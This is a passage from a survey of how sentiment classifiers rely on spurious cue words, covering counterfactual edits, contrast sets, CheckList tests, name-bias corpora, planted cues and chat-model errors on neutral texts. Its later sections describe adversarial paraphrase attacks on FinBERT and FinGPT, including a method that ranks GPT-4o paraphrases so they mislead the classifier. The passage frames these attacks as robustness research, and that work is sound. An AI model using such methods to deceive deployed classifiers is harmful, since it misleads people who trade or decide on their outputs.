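If editors never insert or delete "Spielberg", e is zero, and if every edit reverses the label, s is one. The formula then reduces to (1 − r)/(2 − r). With r = 0.75, as in the imaginary corpus, 80% of the original Spielberg reviews are positive but only 20% of the edited ones are. Editing has reversed the correlation. Both shares are equally far from 50%, so a plot of the edited reviews can look much like a plot of the originals. To bring the share to 50% in the edited reviews alone, editors would have to leave the label unchanged half of the time. The BoolQ edits came close to this, changing the label in 43% of cases for the typical word.

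The formula assumes that edits to a word are unrelated to the new label, which Gardner and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The assumption fails for "masterpiece", which editors delete when they turn praise into a complaint and insert when they turn a complaint into praise. The table combines the original and edited reviews for a hypothetical case in which the word appears in 57 positive and 3 negative reviews both before and after editing.

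| Word | Positive share in originals | Positive share in revisions | Positive share in both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spielberg" | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| "masterpiece" | 57 of 60 (95%) | 57 of 60 (95%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |

When the originals and edits are combined, a word that editors leave alone appears equally often under both labels, while a word they swap stays correlated with its label. The first step of training on the combined data therefore leaves the weight for "spielberg" unchanged and moves the weight for "masterpiece" as usual. Gardner and colleagues looked at originals and edits separately, and Kaushik and colleagues trained on the two together, so both findings can be right.

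The cancellation requires about as many revisions as originals. If we add 1,707 revisions to 19,000 originals, a name that is 80% positive in the originals is still about 75% positive in the mixture. This probably explains why the SVM reached only 76.2% on revisions after training on that mixture, compared with 87.3% after training on equal numbers of originals and revisions. Naive Bayes reached 48.4% after training on the mixture and 91.2% after training on equal numbers. BERT was hardly affected, with 93.9% and 95.1%.

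### Whether revised reviews are a fair test

Crowd workers may write differently from people who review films for pleasure. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell originals from revisions, it was right 77.3% of the time, and even the SVM reached 67.4%. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from unfamiliar wording rather than reliance on cues. The revisions also seem to express opinions more uniformly. Classifiers trained and tested on revisions did better than those trained and tested on originals, by 11.2 points for the SVM and 3.4 for BERT.

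Different wording also weakens the evidence from training on both sets, because a classifier trained on revisions has an advantage when tested on more of them. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) suggests this similarity between training and test data as a reason why training on human edits works best for test reviews that people also edited. Kaushik and colleagues also worried that a classifier might learn to recognise revisions and apply separate rules to them. A linear SVM can't do this with a word like "horror", because it has only one weight for the word. The SVM improved too, so separate rules can't fully explain the gains.

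Texts from other sources are a better test because they resemble neither the originals nor the revisions. Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 3,400 originals with classifiers trained on 3,400 texts that included both originals and revisions. The other sources included Amazon reviews of products such as appliances, gift cards and software, to which film genres seldom apply.

| Classifier | Amazon: originals only / both | Twitter: originals only / both | Yelp: originals only / both |
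|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7% / 77.1% | 61.2% / 66.5% | 81.8% / 87.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9% / 82.6% | 64.6% / 73.9% | 77.5% / 89.6% |
| ELMo | 79.1% / 78.4% | 69.5% / 70.0% | 82.0% / 87.2% |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9% / 82.7% | 55.3% / 68.7% | 78.0% / 86.2% |
| BERT | 80.0% / 85.1% | 79.3% / 82.9% | 85.3% / 89.4% |

The mixture did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Reliance on film-specific words may explain the difference, though the revisions may also have helped by supplying more plain words of praise and blame. The benefit does not extend to every task. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that adding revised text was no better than adding a similar amount of unedited text for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

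Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small regression model to explain why editing should help. Let x₁ be the sentiment of the wording and x₂ the genre, and suppose that only the sentiment affects the label, so that y = ax₁ plus noise. The two features have a correlation of ρ because of some common cause. If a regression could measure the sentiment exactly, it would give the genre no weight. Now suppose it measures the sentiment with a random error of variance τ². If both features have a standard deviation of one, the weights become

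weight on sentiment = a(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

weight on genre = aρτ² / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

With a = 1, ρ = 0.5 and τ² = 0.75, the regression gives sentiment a weight of 0.5 and genre 0.25. Genre is useful because it gives a second, indirect indication of sentiment, which is measured badly. Editing breaks the link between genre and sentiment, so ρ becomes zero and genre gets no weight, however large the measurement error.

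A classifier receives the whole text, so there is no literal measurement error. In an analysis they call speculative, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that imperfect features learned from limited data have a similar effect. On this account, BERT should depend less on genre than the SVM because it extracts sentiment more accurately, and its smaller drops in accuracy fit that prediction.

They tested one of its consequences by replacing parts of the training reviews with random words. Replacing the passages that people had identified as relevant to the sentiment lowered an SVM's accuracy by about 11% on IMDb and 28.7% on Yelp. Replacing the other passages lowered its accuracy by about 10% on IMDb but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp. The other words helped on film reviews and slightly hurt on business reviews, as we would expect if many of them were cues specific to films. This pattern did not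 appear when they chose the passages using a model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each word.

Language models can now do the editing that Kaushik and colleagues paid people to do. *iFlip* (2026) uses models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to revise IMDb reviews. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model classify a review and then make the smallest edit that would reverse its answer. In one short example, the model replaced the whole description of the film after "The movie was". Such an edit reverses the opinion but is a poor test of cue words, because it leaves almost none of the original wording to mislead a classifier.

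### Contrast sets written by researchers

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the people who build a dataset, rather than crowd workers, edit its test items, since they know best what it is meant to test. Their edits produce contrast sets, each made up of slightly altered versions of one test item, usually with a different correct label. The paper also recommends that the editors work without seeing a model's answers, so that they do not tailor the test to that model's weaknesses.

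For IMDb, three annotators spent about 70 hours writing and checking new versions of 588 reviews from the validation and test sets that Kaushik and colleagues had used. In one negative review, the writer had high hopes for a film despite a bad newspaper review, was "extremely tolerant", and "felt quite sick by the end". The new version kept the high hopes and the bad newspaper review, but the writer was "extremely amused" and "felt quite happy by the end".

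Gardner, Basmova and colleagues used the same BERT setup and training data as the earlier study, so the two kinds of edits can be compared. BERT scored 93.8% on the original test reviews and 84.2% on the new versions. This 9.6-point drop was about twice the 4.9 points it had lost on the crowd workers' revisions after training on 19,000 reviews.

Researchers who had not written the edits classified at least 100 reviews in both versions almost equally well, scoring 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. Unclear or mislabelled edits therefore can't explain BERT's errors, although unfamiliar wording could still have affected BERT more than it affected people.

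They also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets for which a model classifies every version correctly, including the original. Suppose a classifier ignores the changed words and gives both versions of each review the same answer. It will be right about one version and wrong about the other, so its accuracy will be 50% and its consistency zero. A classifier that guesses at random would also score 50% on accuracy, on average, because accuracy counts each text separately, but it would get both versions right a quarter of the time.

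BERT's consistency, the share of reviews for which it classified both versions correctly, was 77.8%. That is about as low as its error rates of 6.2% and 15.8% on the two versions allow, so it almost never misclassified both versions of a review. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect it to misclassify both versions of about five of the 488 test reviews. The difference is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if the unchanged words pulled both versions towards the same label, which would be right for one and wrong for the other.

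Sentiment was one of the easier cases. Among the ten datasets that Gardner, Basmova and colleagues edited, only one, on arguments for and against a claim, had a higher consistency than IMDb. A test of sentence grammar had the lowest reported consistency for a purely linguistic task, at 17.3%. A high score is only partial reassurance, because a contrast set can expose a model's errors on small variations of a text but can't rule out errors on variations nobody wrote. An error on a contrast set also doesn't identify the word responsible, since an editor may have changed several things at once.

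### Negation and names in commercial systems

To find out which ability a classifier lacks, a tester can write simple texts that isolate one ability at a time. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed a method for this called CheckList, modelled on the way engineers test software. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test consists of simple sentences with known labels, such as "The food is not poor."
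- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one person's name with another.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect, such as adding "You are lame" to a message, which should not make it more positive.

Testers can use templates to produce the sentences in large numbers. For example, they can vary the negation, the verb and the object in "I didn't love the food" and generate every combination. Invariance and directional tests can also use unlabeled real texts, because they compare a classifier's predictions with each other.

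Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results when they repeated the tests in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, which share a design but were pretrained differently, after fine-tuning both on SST-2. The table shows how often each system failed some of the tests. For the name and place tests, they replaced words in messages to airlines and counted a failure if the predicted sentiment changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

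| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated complaint ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negated praise with other words in between | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Changed opinion ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it") | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
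| Different person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

The systems apparently responded to "awful" and did not apply the negation that followed it. "Awful" is a real sentiment word, whereas the name and place tests are closer to the Spielberg problem. Google's answer changed in about one in seven name tests and one in five place tests, even though the opinion was the same.

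Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the trouble with negation. About 18% of the sentences in the SST-2 validation set contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of them correctly, close to its overall accuracy of 92.7%. Unlike the template sentences, where the answer depends on the negation, most of these sentences probably contain other evidence of the opinion, so a classifier can get them right without working out what the negation applies to.

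All the sentences in a test share one or a few patterns, so a failure rate of 100% means that a system fails on those patterns, not that it fails on all negations. The test does not measure how often customers write such sentences. BERT and RoBERTa also had a disadvantage on tests with neutral sentences, because SST-2 has only positive and negative labels. BERT failed on 98.4% of the negated neutral sentences, such as "This aircraft is not private", which it should have classified as neutral.

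Words for a person's identity can also act as cues. The commercial services always labelled simple sentences such as "I am a black woman" as "neutral". BERT always labelled them "negative" if the description was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, but "positive" for others, including Asian and straight. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the commercial services could pass these tests and still be unfair.

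They also spent about five hours with the team that maintained Microsoft's service, without showing the team the existing tests. The team already used public benchmarks and its own test sets, including one for negation, and added examples whenever customers reported errors. In the session it came up with about 30 tests, had time to build about 20, and still found many faults it had not known about. The new tests covered indirect criticism such as "I wish it was good" and opinions inside hashtags, such as "#IHateYou". Microsoft's systems have presumably changed since then, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the service today.

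### Scores for different people's names

An invariance test counts only changes large enough to affect the answer, so it can miss a classifier that gives slightly lower scores to one group of names. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus to detect such differences.

The corpus has 8,640 sentences made from eleven templates. Seven templates combine a person with an emotion word, as in "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", and four contain no emotion word, as in "I saw Amanda in the market". Each sentence refers to the person by one of 40 first names, half associated with African Americans and half with European Americans, or by one of 20 phrases such as "my son" and "my daughter".

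Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus in a 2018 competition in which 50 teams submitted 219 sets of predictions for English tweets. For each tweet, the systems predicted the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive the writer felt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams also ran their systems on the corpus, but learned its purpose only after the competition. The sentences have no correct scores, so nobody could compute a system's accuracy on them, but its scores could still be compared with each other because they should not depend on who is mentioned.

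For race, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared a sentence's average score with African American names to its average score with European American names, for each of the 144 combinations of template and emotion word. They counted a submission as biased if the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the 438 tests they ran, one for gender and one for race per submission.

| Predicted quantity | Submissions | No significant difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
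|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Positive feeling | 36 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness for African American names, and more joy and positive feeling for European American ones. The gender results were less one-sided. Of the 36 submissions that predicted positive feeling, 22 scored sentences about women higher, 9 scored sentences about men higher, and 5 showed no significant difference.

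The average differences were small, at most 0.03 for the submissions with a significant bias. For sentiment and race, the 29 systems that favoured European American names typically scored African American names about 0.01 lower. Such a difference rarely changes the label of a clearly worded text, but it can change the order of texts with similar scores. For single pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, the difference reached 0.34, a third of the scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open how much the smaller differences matter in practice, because that depends on how the scores are used.

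A system could show no significant difference overall and still score sentences differently depending on the person mentioned. For anger, the twelve submissions with no significant gender difference had typical gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice the average for all submissions, but the gaps cancelled out across sentences. The corpus therefore detects a consistent preference for one group, while an invariance test with a fixed threshold detects large changes in either direction. Most of the submissions without a significant difference also predicted the emotions in real tweets poorly.

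The organisers' baseline was an SVM that used only words from the training tweets. Its scores for the two groups of names differed by less than 0.002, and it gave slightly higher sentiment scores to African American names, the opposite of most submissions. Many teams had also used pretrained text features and emotion dictionaries, so the larger racial differences may have come from those resources instead of the labelled tweets. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not know enough about each team's materials to trace the cause, and they note that a learning method can strengthen, reverse or hide a bias in its training data.

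## Whether pretrained and large language models still rely on cue words

Pretraining may already have solved much of the cue-word problem, but some researchers have found that pretrained models still react to words that express no opinion. BERT lost much less accuracy on the revised film reviews than the word-count models did. The strongest evidence that pretraining helps comes from *UNMASK*, in which Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava searched film reviews for misleading word patterns and found none that changed BERT's answers, although most of their patterns were sentiment words.

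### An automatic search for cues

A tester usually has to think of a cue before testing a classifier for it. Ravuru and Srivastava used language models to propose the cues instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training texts in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposes up to five recurring patterns that a classifier should not need, and writes each as a line of code that is true or false for any text. One such line checks whether a review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful".
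2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and a program removes near-duplicates. A statistical test keeps the patterns associated with a label, provided that the association also appears in a separate 30% of the texts. The ten best patterns remain.
3. The screening test described earlier removes the patterns that the classifier shows no sign of using.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing what it should be. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

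The odds ratio measures the strength of an association. It is the odds of the label in texts with the pattern divided by the odds in texts without it. In the imaginary corpus, the odds of a positive label are 320 to 80, or 4, for reviews that mention Spielberg and 4,680 to 4,920, or 0.95, for the rest. The odds ratio is 4.2, well above the minimum of 1.5 in the second step.

Ravuru and Srivastava first tried the inference task, where BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns. One was word overlap between the two sentences, and removing it lowered the probability by up to 15 points. The exception was the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, which paired words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second. Removing it had no significant effect, though with only 27 edited examples the test could easily have missed an effect. So the procedure can detect reliance,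 but a strong association in the data does not guarantee that the model relies on the pattern.

For sentiment, they fine-tuned BERT once on SST-2 and once on IMDb.

| | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns selected | 10 | 10 |
| Average odds ratio | 4.94 | 5.14 |
| Patterns with enough texts to test | 5 | 8 |
| Patterns BERT relied on | 0 | 0 |
| Average change in probability after removal | −0.26 points | −0.67 points |

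### What the film review result covers

All ten IMDb patterns are lists of opinion words, including negative words such as "stupid", "crap", "sucks" and "terrible" and positive words such as "brilliant", "incredible" and "amazing". One unusual pattern requires "favorite" together with a negative word such as "not" or "no". Its code also matches these letters inside other words, such as "know" or "another", so the pattern probably matches almost any long review that contains "favorite". The SST-2 patterns are similar, apart from a group of phrases such as "not enough" and "too much", which had a purity of 100% but occurred in only 0.8% of negative sentences. Neither list contains an actor, a director or a genre.

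Under the causal definition, most of these words are not spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point to explain why they expected to find no reliance. They say sentiment words correlate with the label because those words are what the task measures.

GPT-4o had to remove "excellent" without substituting a synonym or changing the sentiment, so the edited review had to express the praise in another way. BERT's probability hardly changed, so it recognised the opinion without "excellent" or a synonym. A classifier that only counted a short list of adjectives would have done worse.

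But *UNMASK* also describes these words as correlations that the models have learned to ignore, and the experiment doesn't establish that. An IMDb review in the study has 231 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, so other praise usually remains after an edit. When a classifier is confident, removing a word with a large weight can also change the probability very little. In the word-count model, a review with a score of 5 has a 99.3% probability of being positive. Removing a word with a weight of 1 lowers the probability to 98.2%, a fall of 1.1 points, which is below the threshold. In a mixed review with a score of 0.5, removing the same word lowers the probability from 62% to 38%.

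The choice of texts probably added to this problem. For the inference task, Ravuru and Srivastava edited training examples whose label agreed with the pattern. If they chose the reviews in the same way, they tested BERT on reviews it had been trained on, in which the cue and the rest of the text indicated the same sentiment.

The screening test, which covers reviews where the cue and the label conflict, gave a less reassuring result. According to the appendix, all eight IMDb patterns passed it, meaning that BERT chose the pattern's label more often for reviews that contained the pattern but had the opposite label than for reviews without the pattern. This does not prove reliance either, since a negative review that contains "brilliant" is often mixed or sarcastic and may be difficult to classify for other reasons. The procedure therefore goes on to edit the texts, but the edits do not establish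 what happens in these difficult reviews.

A director's name would also be unlikely to pass the earlier steps. GPT-4o's instructions were to propose only patterns that recur within a batch of 40 texts. GPT-2 learned the planted actors' names at a frequency of 0.3%, but a name that rare appears twice or more in fewer than 1% of batches. It would occur in about 15 of the 5,000 texts, and only four or five of those would be in the part set aside for confirming the association. Even if all of them had the same label, chance would produce that result too often for the name to pass. The procedure is better at finding groups of related words, and on a toxicity dataset it found that BERT relied on words for religious and ethnic groups.

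Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the sentiment result comes from one random seed and one architecture. A different seed or architecture could change the result. In the inference task, RoBERTa ignored three patterns that BERT relied on, although both models had the same training data. A human reviewer checked 100 of the automatic edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label, but none of the 100 came from the sentiment datasets.

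### "Honestly" and other planted cues

Experimenters can test how a pretrained model responds to a cue unrelated to the opinion by planting one, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with actors' names. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted a wider range of cues because they thought the cues in earlier experiments were too obvious to affect a sophisticated model.

The researchers inserted the word "honestly" at the start of a random sentence in some Yelp reviews. In the strongest version, they added it to none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and all of the five-star reviews. They then tested the classifier on reviews with the same link between word and rating, and on reviews with the link reversed, so that every one-star review contained "honestly" and no five-star review did.

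If all five ratings are equally common, a classifier that looks only for "honestly" should answer "five stars" when it finds the word and "one star" when it does not. It will be right 40% of the time on the first test, compared with 20% for guessing, and 0% of the time on the second.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the kind of cue. One version used any of 15 phrases that mean roughly the same as "honestly", such as "frankly speaking". Another opened the review with "I wrote this review in" and the name of a place, which was more likely to be a country for high ratings and a city for low ones. In two more versions, a language model rewrote the texts, using a formal or casual style in one and the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway in the other. They repeated these tests on GoEmotions, a dataset of short comments, using four labels from neutral to excitement. The table shows BERT's accuracy,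 averaged over five training runs.

| Planted cue | Yelp: same link / reversed | GoEmotions: same link / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 63.4% / 36.4% | 91.4% / 20.3% |
| One of 15 similar phrases | 63.5% / 44.8% | 91.0% / 50.2% |
| Country or city | 65.0% / 38.1% | 91.5% / 33.7% |
| Formal or casual style | 60.8% / 41.5% | 89.1% / 30.2% |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4% / 33.3% | 73.7% / 18.7% |

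BERT used every one of these cues. On Yelp, it got 36.4% right even when the link between "honestly" and the label was reversed, so it was still using the rest of the review. The drop in accuracy from the test with the link intact to the one with it reversed overstates the harm, because the cue had raised accuracy on the first test.

The result for countries and cities is the most revealing, because the test reviews named places that did not occur in the training reviews. BERT could not have memorised the rating that went with each name, so it must have learned that countries go with high ratings and cities with low ones, presumably using knowledge from pretraining to tell them apart. Pretraining can therefore make a cue more general. A word-count model trained on Spielberg reviews learns nothing about directors who are absent from its training data, but a pretrained model could in principle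 learn to favour famous directors as a group.

An opinion about something else can also act as a cue. Zhou and colleagues tested BERT on beer reviews, where the task was to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). They attached an aroma review with the same rating to each palate review. BERT's accuracy was 91.2% when the two ratings matched and 69.5% when they did not. The gap was smaller, at 78.8% and 66.4%, when a passage about aroma was added more often to reviews with high palate ratings, regardless of the passage's own verdict. The first case resembles a common problem in real reviews, where a customer who praises the food usually praises the service too.

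Zhou and colleagues also tested three larger language models from Meta: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They found that larger models were not reliably more robust and that no model resisted every type of cue. The cues in the experiment were far stronger than most natural ones, since no ordinary word appears in every five-star review and never in a one-star review. The experiment therefore shows which cues a model can learn but doesn't establish which ones it picks up from real reviews.

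A language model can also learn a cue from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Users often include a few labelled examples to show the model what they want. If every favourable example mentions Spielberg, the model may treat the name as a sign of favourable sentiment. Tang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models of the time picked up shortcuts from examples in their prompts.

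### Neutral texts and chat models

A chat model given only an instruction cannot pick up cue words from labelled training texts or from examples in the prompt, but it may still have learned to associate words with a sentiment during pretraining. Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, looked for such associations in texts that human annotators had labelled neutral. They call the problem polarity association bias.

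GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative and explained that the writer was not looking forward to the new week at work or school. The text contains no such complaint. "Monday" is a spurious cue here, and the model filled in the opinion that people often express about Mondays. GPT-3.5 also labelled a headline about "courageous" Americans positive and cited that word. This case is less clear, because "courageous" does express approval, even if the annotators considered the headline neutral.

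Chen and colleagues tested five instruction-following models on 7,323 neutral tweets and 12,748 neutral comments from GoEmotions. They compared these models with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on tweets. The table shows how often each model wrongly labelled neutral texts positive or negative.

| Model | Tweets: positive / negative | GoEmotions: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on tweets | 14.3% / 13.0% | 14.0% / 43.2% |
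| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1% / 33.3% | 17.1% / 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% / 21.9% | 32.8% / 42.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 49.2% / 26.5% | 26.1% / 52.0% |
| DeepSeek LLM, 7 billion parameters | 39.6% / 39.1% | 10.6% / 80.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 54.7% / 35.5% | 25.8% / 60.4% |

Every chat model misclassified more than 60% of the neutral texts in both datasets. RoBERTa misclassified 27% of the tweets but 57% of the GoEmotions comments. A model fine-tuned on GoEmotions misclassified only 21% of those comments. Fine-tuning thus seems to help mainly on texts like those in the training data.

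The errors could be due to cue words, or the chat models and the annotators could have drawn the line between neutral and mild opinion in different places. A fine-tuned model learns the annotators' line from thousands of labels, but a chat model has to infer it from a one-sentence instruction. Chen and colleagues reworded the instruction and found that the total error rates changed by only about 4 to 6 points, but rewording would not help if every version left the line equally vague.

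The size of the errors is also uncertain. Llama 3.1 recognised only 24% of the neutral tweets in the main test, but a Llama 3 model recognised at least 42% in a separate test on 3,000 tweets. The 42% is the lowest share consistent with that model's F1 score of 0.59, which combines the share of neutral tweets recognised with the share of "neutral" answers that were correct. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or different instructions, but either way the error rate seems to depend heavily on the setup.

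To connect the errors to words, Chen and colleagues used a dictionary that assigns words to categories such as work, family, money, religion and death. For each category, they grouped the neutral texts by the share of their words that belonged to it and calculated each group's error rate. Many of the correlations between word share and error rate were moderate (above 0.3) or strong (above 0.6). GPT-4's correlations were not clearly weaker than GPT-3.5's. RoBERTa's were weak on tweets but much stronger on the GoEmotions comments.

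These correlations can make the link between work-related words and errors look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues gave every text the error rate of its group before calculating the correlations, which removes the variation within groups. If the error rate rises steadily from 70% among texts with few work-related words to 80% among texts with many, the correlation can be close to 1, even though the number of such words in a text barely helps to predict whether the model gets it wrong.

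Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not show that the words cause the errors. Changing "Monday" to "Wednesday" and checking whether the model's answer changes would test this directly. All five chat models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are poor evidence about newer systems.

### Rewording financial news

Financial text allows a different kind of test, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and a classifier should give each wording the same label. FinBERT is a version of BERT trained for financial sentiment, and FinGPT is a larger language model adapted to finance. Researchers often test both on the Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news labelled positive, negative or neutral.

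Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment Spin*, used GPT-3 to reword sentences so that methods based on lists of positive and negative words would misjudge them. This worked for nearly 99% of the negative sentences, while models such as BERT remained robust. But avoiding the words on a list does not necessarily make a sentence difficult for BERT. Leippold and Can Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, tailored the rewordings to the classifier under attack and found both FinBERT and FinGPT highly vulnerable on three datasets.

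The most detailed published account of their method outside the study itself is a blog review of its 2026 journal version by tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of each sentence. A program then ranks the paraphrases by

similarity to the original according to GPT-4o / similarity to the original according to the classifier

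A high ratio means that the paraphrase hardly changes the meaning but greatly changes the classifier's internal representation of the sentence. A paraphrase with similarities of 0.95 in meaning and 0.90 in representation has a ratio of 1.06. Another, with 0.93 and 0.60, has a ratio of 1.55 and is the better candidate. GPT-4o checks that the sentiment is the same, and the attack tries at most the top three paraphrases.

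The blog calls this a black-box attack, meaning one that needs no access to the classifier's internals, while Leippold and Can Turetken call it white-box. White-box fits better because the attack needs the classifier's internal representations to calculate the ratio, although it doesn't use the gradients that many white-box methods need.

| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original PhraseBank sentences | 97.2% | 99.2% |
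| Accuracy on reworded PhraseBank sentences | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| PhraseBank predictions changed | 30% | 22% |
| Predictions changed on financial tweets | 54% | Low forties |
| Predictions changed on SEntFiN, a set of financial news texts | 50% | Low forties |

These figures come from tommijohnsen. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) independently supports the two starting accuracies. It reports 97.2% for FinBERT and 98.7% for FinGPT on the PhraseBank sentences whose label all annotators agreed on, but 89.0% and 92.0% on the full set, which includes sentences with as little as 50% agreement. The attack therefore seems to have started from the clearest sentences. FinBERT's training data also came from the PhraseBank, so part of its 97.2% may reflect exposure to the exact wording during training. Can Türetken's master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity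 Optimization*, likewise found FinGPT more robust, with an average error of up to 0.48 after an attack, compared with 0.67 for FinBERT.

The review describes three common kinds of failure, and two of them clearly involve cue words. In the first, FinBERT labels a sentence positive when it says a company "narrowed its net loss", but negative when a paraphrase says the loss "fell", although both report good news. "Fell" usually accompanies bad news in financial text because profits and sales are mentioned more often than losses. The word matters to the sentiment, but its effect depends on what it applies to, like that of "not" in a film review. In the second, a company expects its sales "to fall between" two figures. The verb only gives a range, yet FinBERT labels the sentence negative. This "fall" is a spurious cue in the strict sense, because replacing it with "be" leaves the meaning unchanged.

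The remaining kind of failure occurs when a paraphrase gives the old and new figures without a word such as "rose" or "up", so the classifier would have to compare the numbers. The blog's opening example doesn't fit this explanation. It rewords "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" as "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million", which a model can mistake for neutral. The second version contains both "increased" and "up" and lacks only "rose" and the percentage, so the model may have relied on one of those or on the sentence's overall form.

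FinGPT's mistakes were milder. Under attack, about 35% of its positive predictions on the two other datasets became neutral, and fewer than 11% became negative. Someone who trades on the predictions loses less from a missed signal than from a reversed one.

The attack searches for the paraphrases most likely to mislead the classifier, so the rates of changed predictions don't measure how often ordinary rewording would mislead it. If each of three attempts had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only about 11% per attempt would produce a 30% success rate per sentence. Randomly chosen paraphrases would probably succeed even less often, since the three are the best of 25. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they preserved the sentiment, so some of the classifier's apparent errors could be GPT-4o's.

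Stronger attacks succeed more often. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report a success rate of 93.4% against models such as FinBERT. They optimised the text to change the prediction as well as to stay fluent and keep its meaning, so their result is evidence of how much a determined attacker can achieve, and only indirect evidence about whether the models rely on particular words.

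### When a paraphrase can change the answer

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) develops a theory of why some sentences are more vulnerable than others. It treats a paraphrase as a small change δ in a continuous space. To a first approximation, the change moves the classifier's representation of the sentence by Aδ and a separate representation of its meaning by Bδ, where A and B are matrices. The most dangerous direction is the one that maximises

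‖Aδ‖² / ‖Bδ‖²

This is called a generalised Rayleigh quotient, and its largest value λ is the largest number for which AᵀAv = λBᵀBv has a non-zero solution v. A paraphrase that changes the meaning by at most ε can move the classifier's representation by at most ε√λ. With λ = 9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.3. Such a paraphrase therefore can't change the label of a sentence that lies 0.5 from the boundary between two labels, but it might change the label of one that lies 0.2 from it.

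The ratio is closely related to the one that Leippold and Can Turetken used to rank paraphrases, since both are used to find rewordings that change the classifier's representation a lot but the meaning only a little. The theory also explains how a classifier can be accurate but fragile. Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary a sentence is on, while robustness also depends on how far the sentence is from the boundary and how much the representation changes with wording. The guarantee is only approximate for real text, because a writer replaces whole words and can't make arbitrarily small changes. The paper therefore also works out how closely a finite list of paraphrases can approach the worst case, and it tests the theory with FinBERT and the PhraseBank.

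The blog review suggests that frontier language models would avoid these failures because, unlike FinBERT, they classify text by its meaning. The experiment on FinBERT and FinGPT doesn't test that claim, since GPT-4o wrote and checked the paraphrases but wasn't one of the classifiers tested. A direct test would give newer models the same pairs of sentences and have people, rather than a language model, confirm that both sentences in each pair have the same sentiment.

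## What happens when writers or text generators aim at the score

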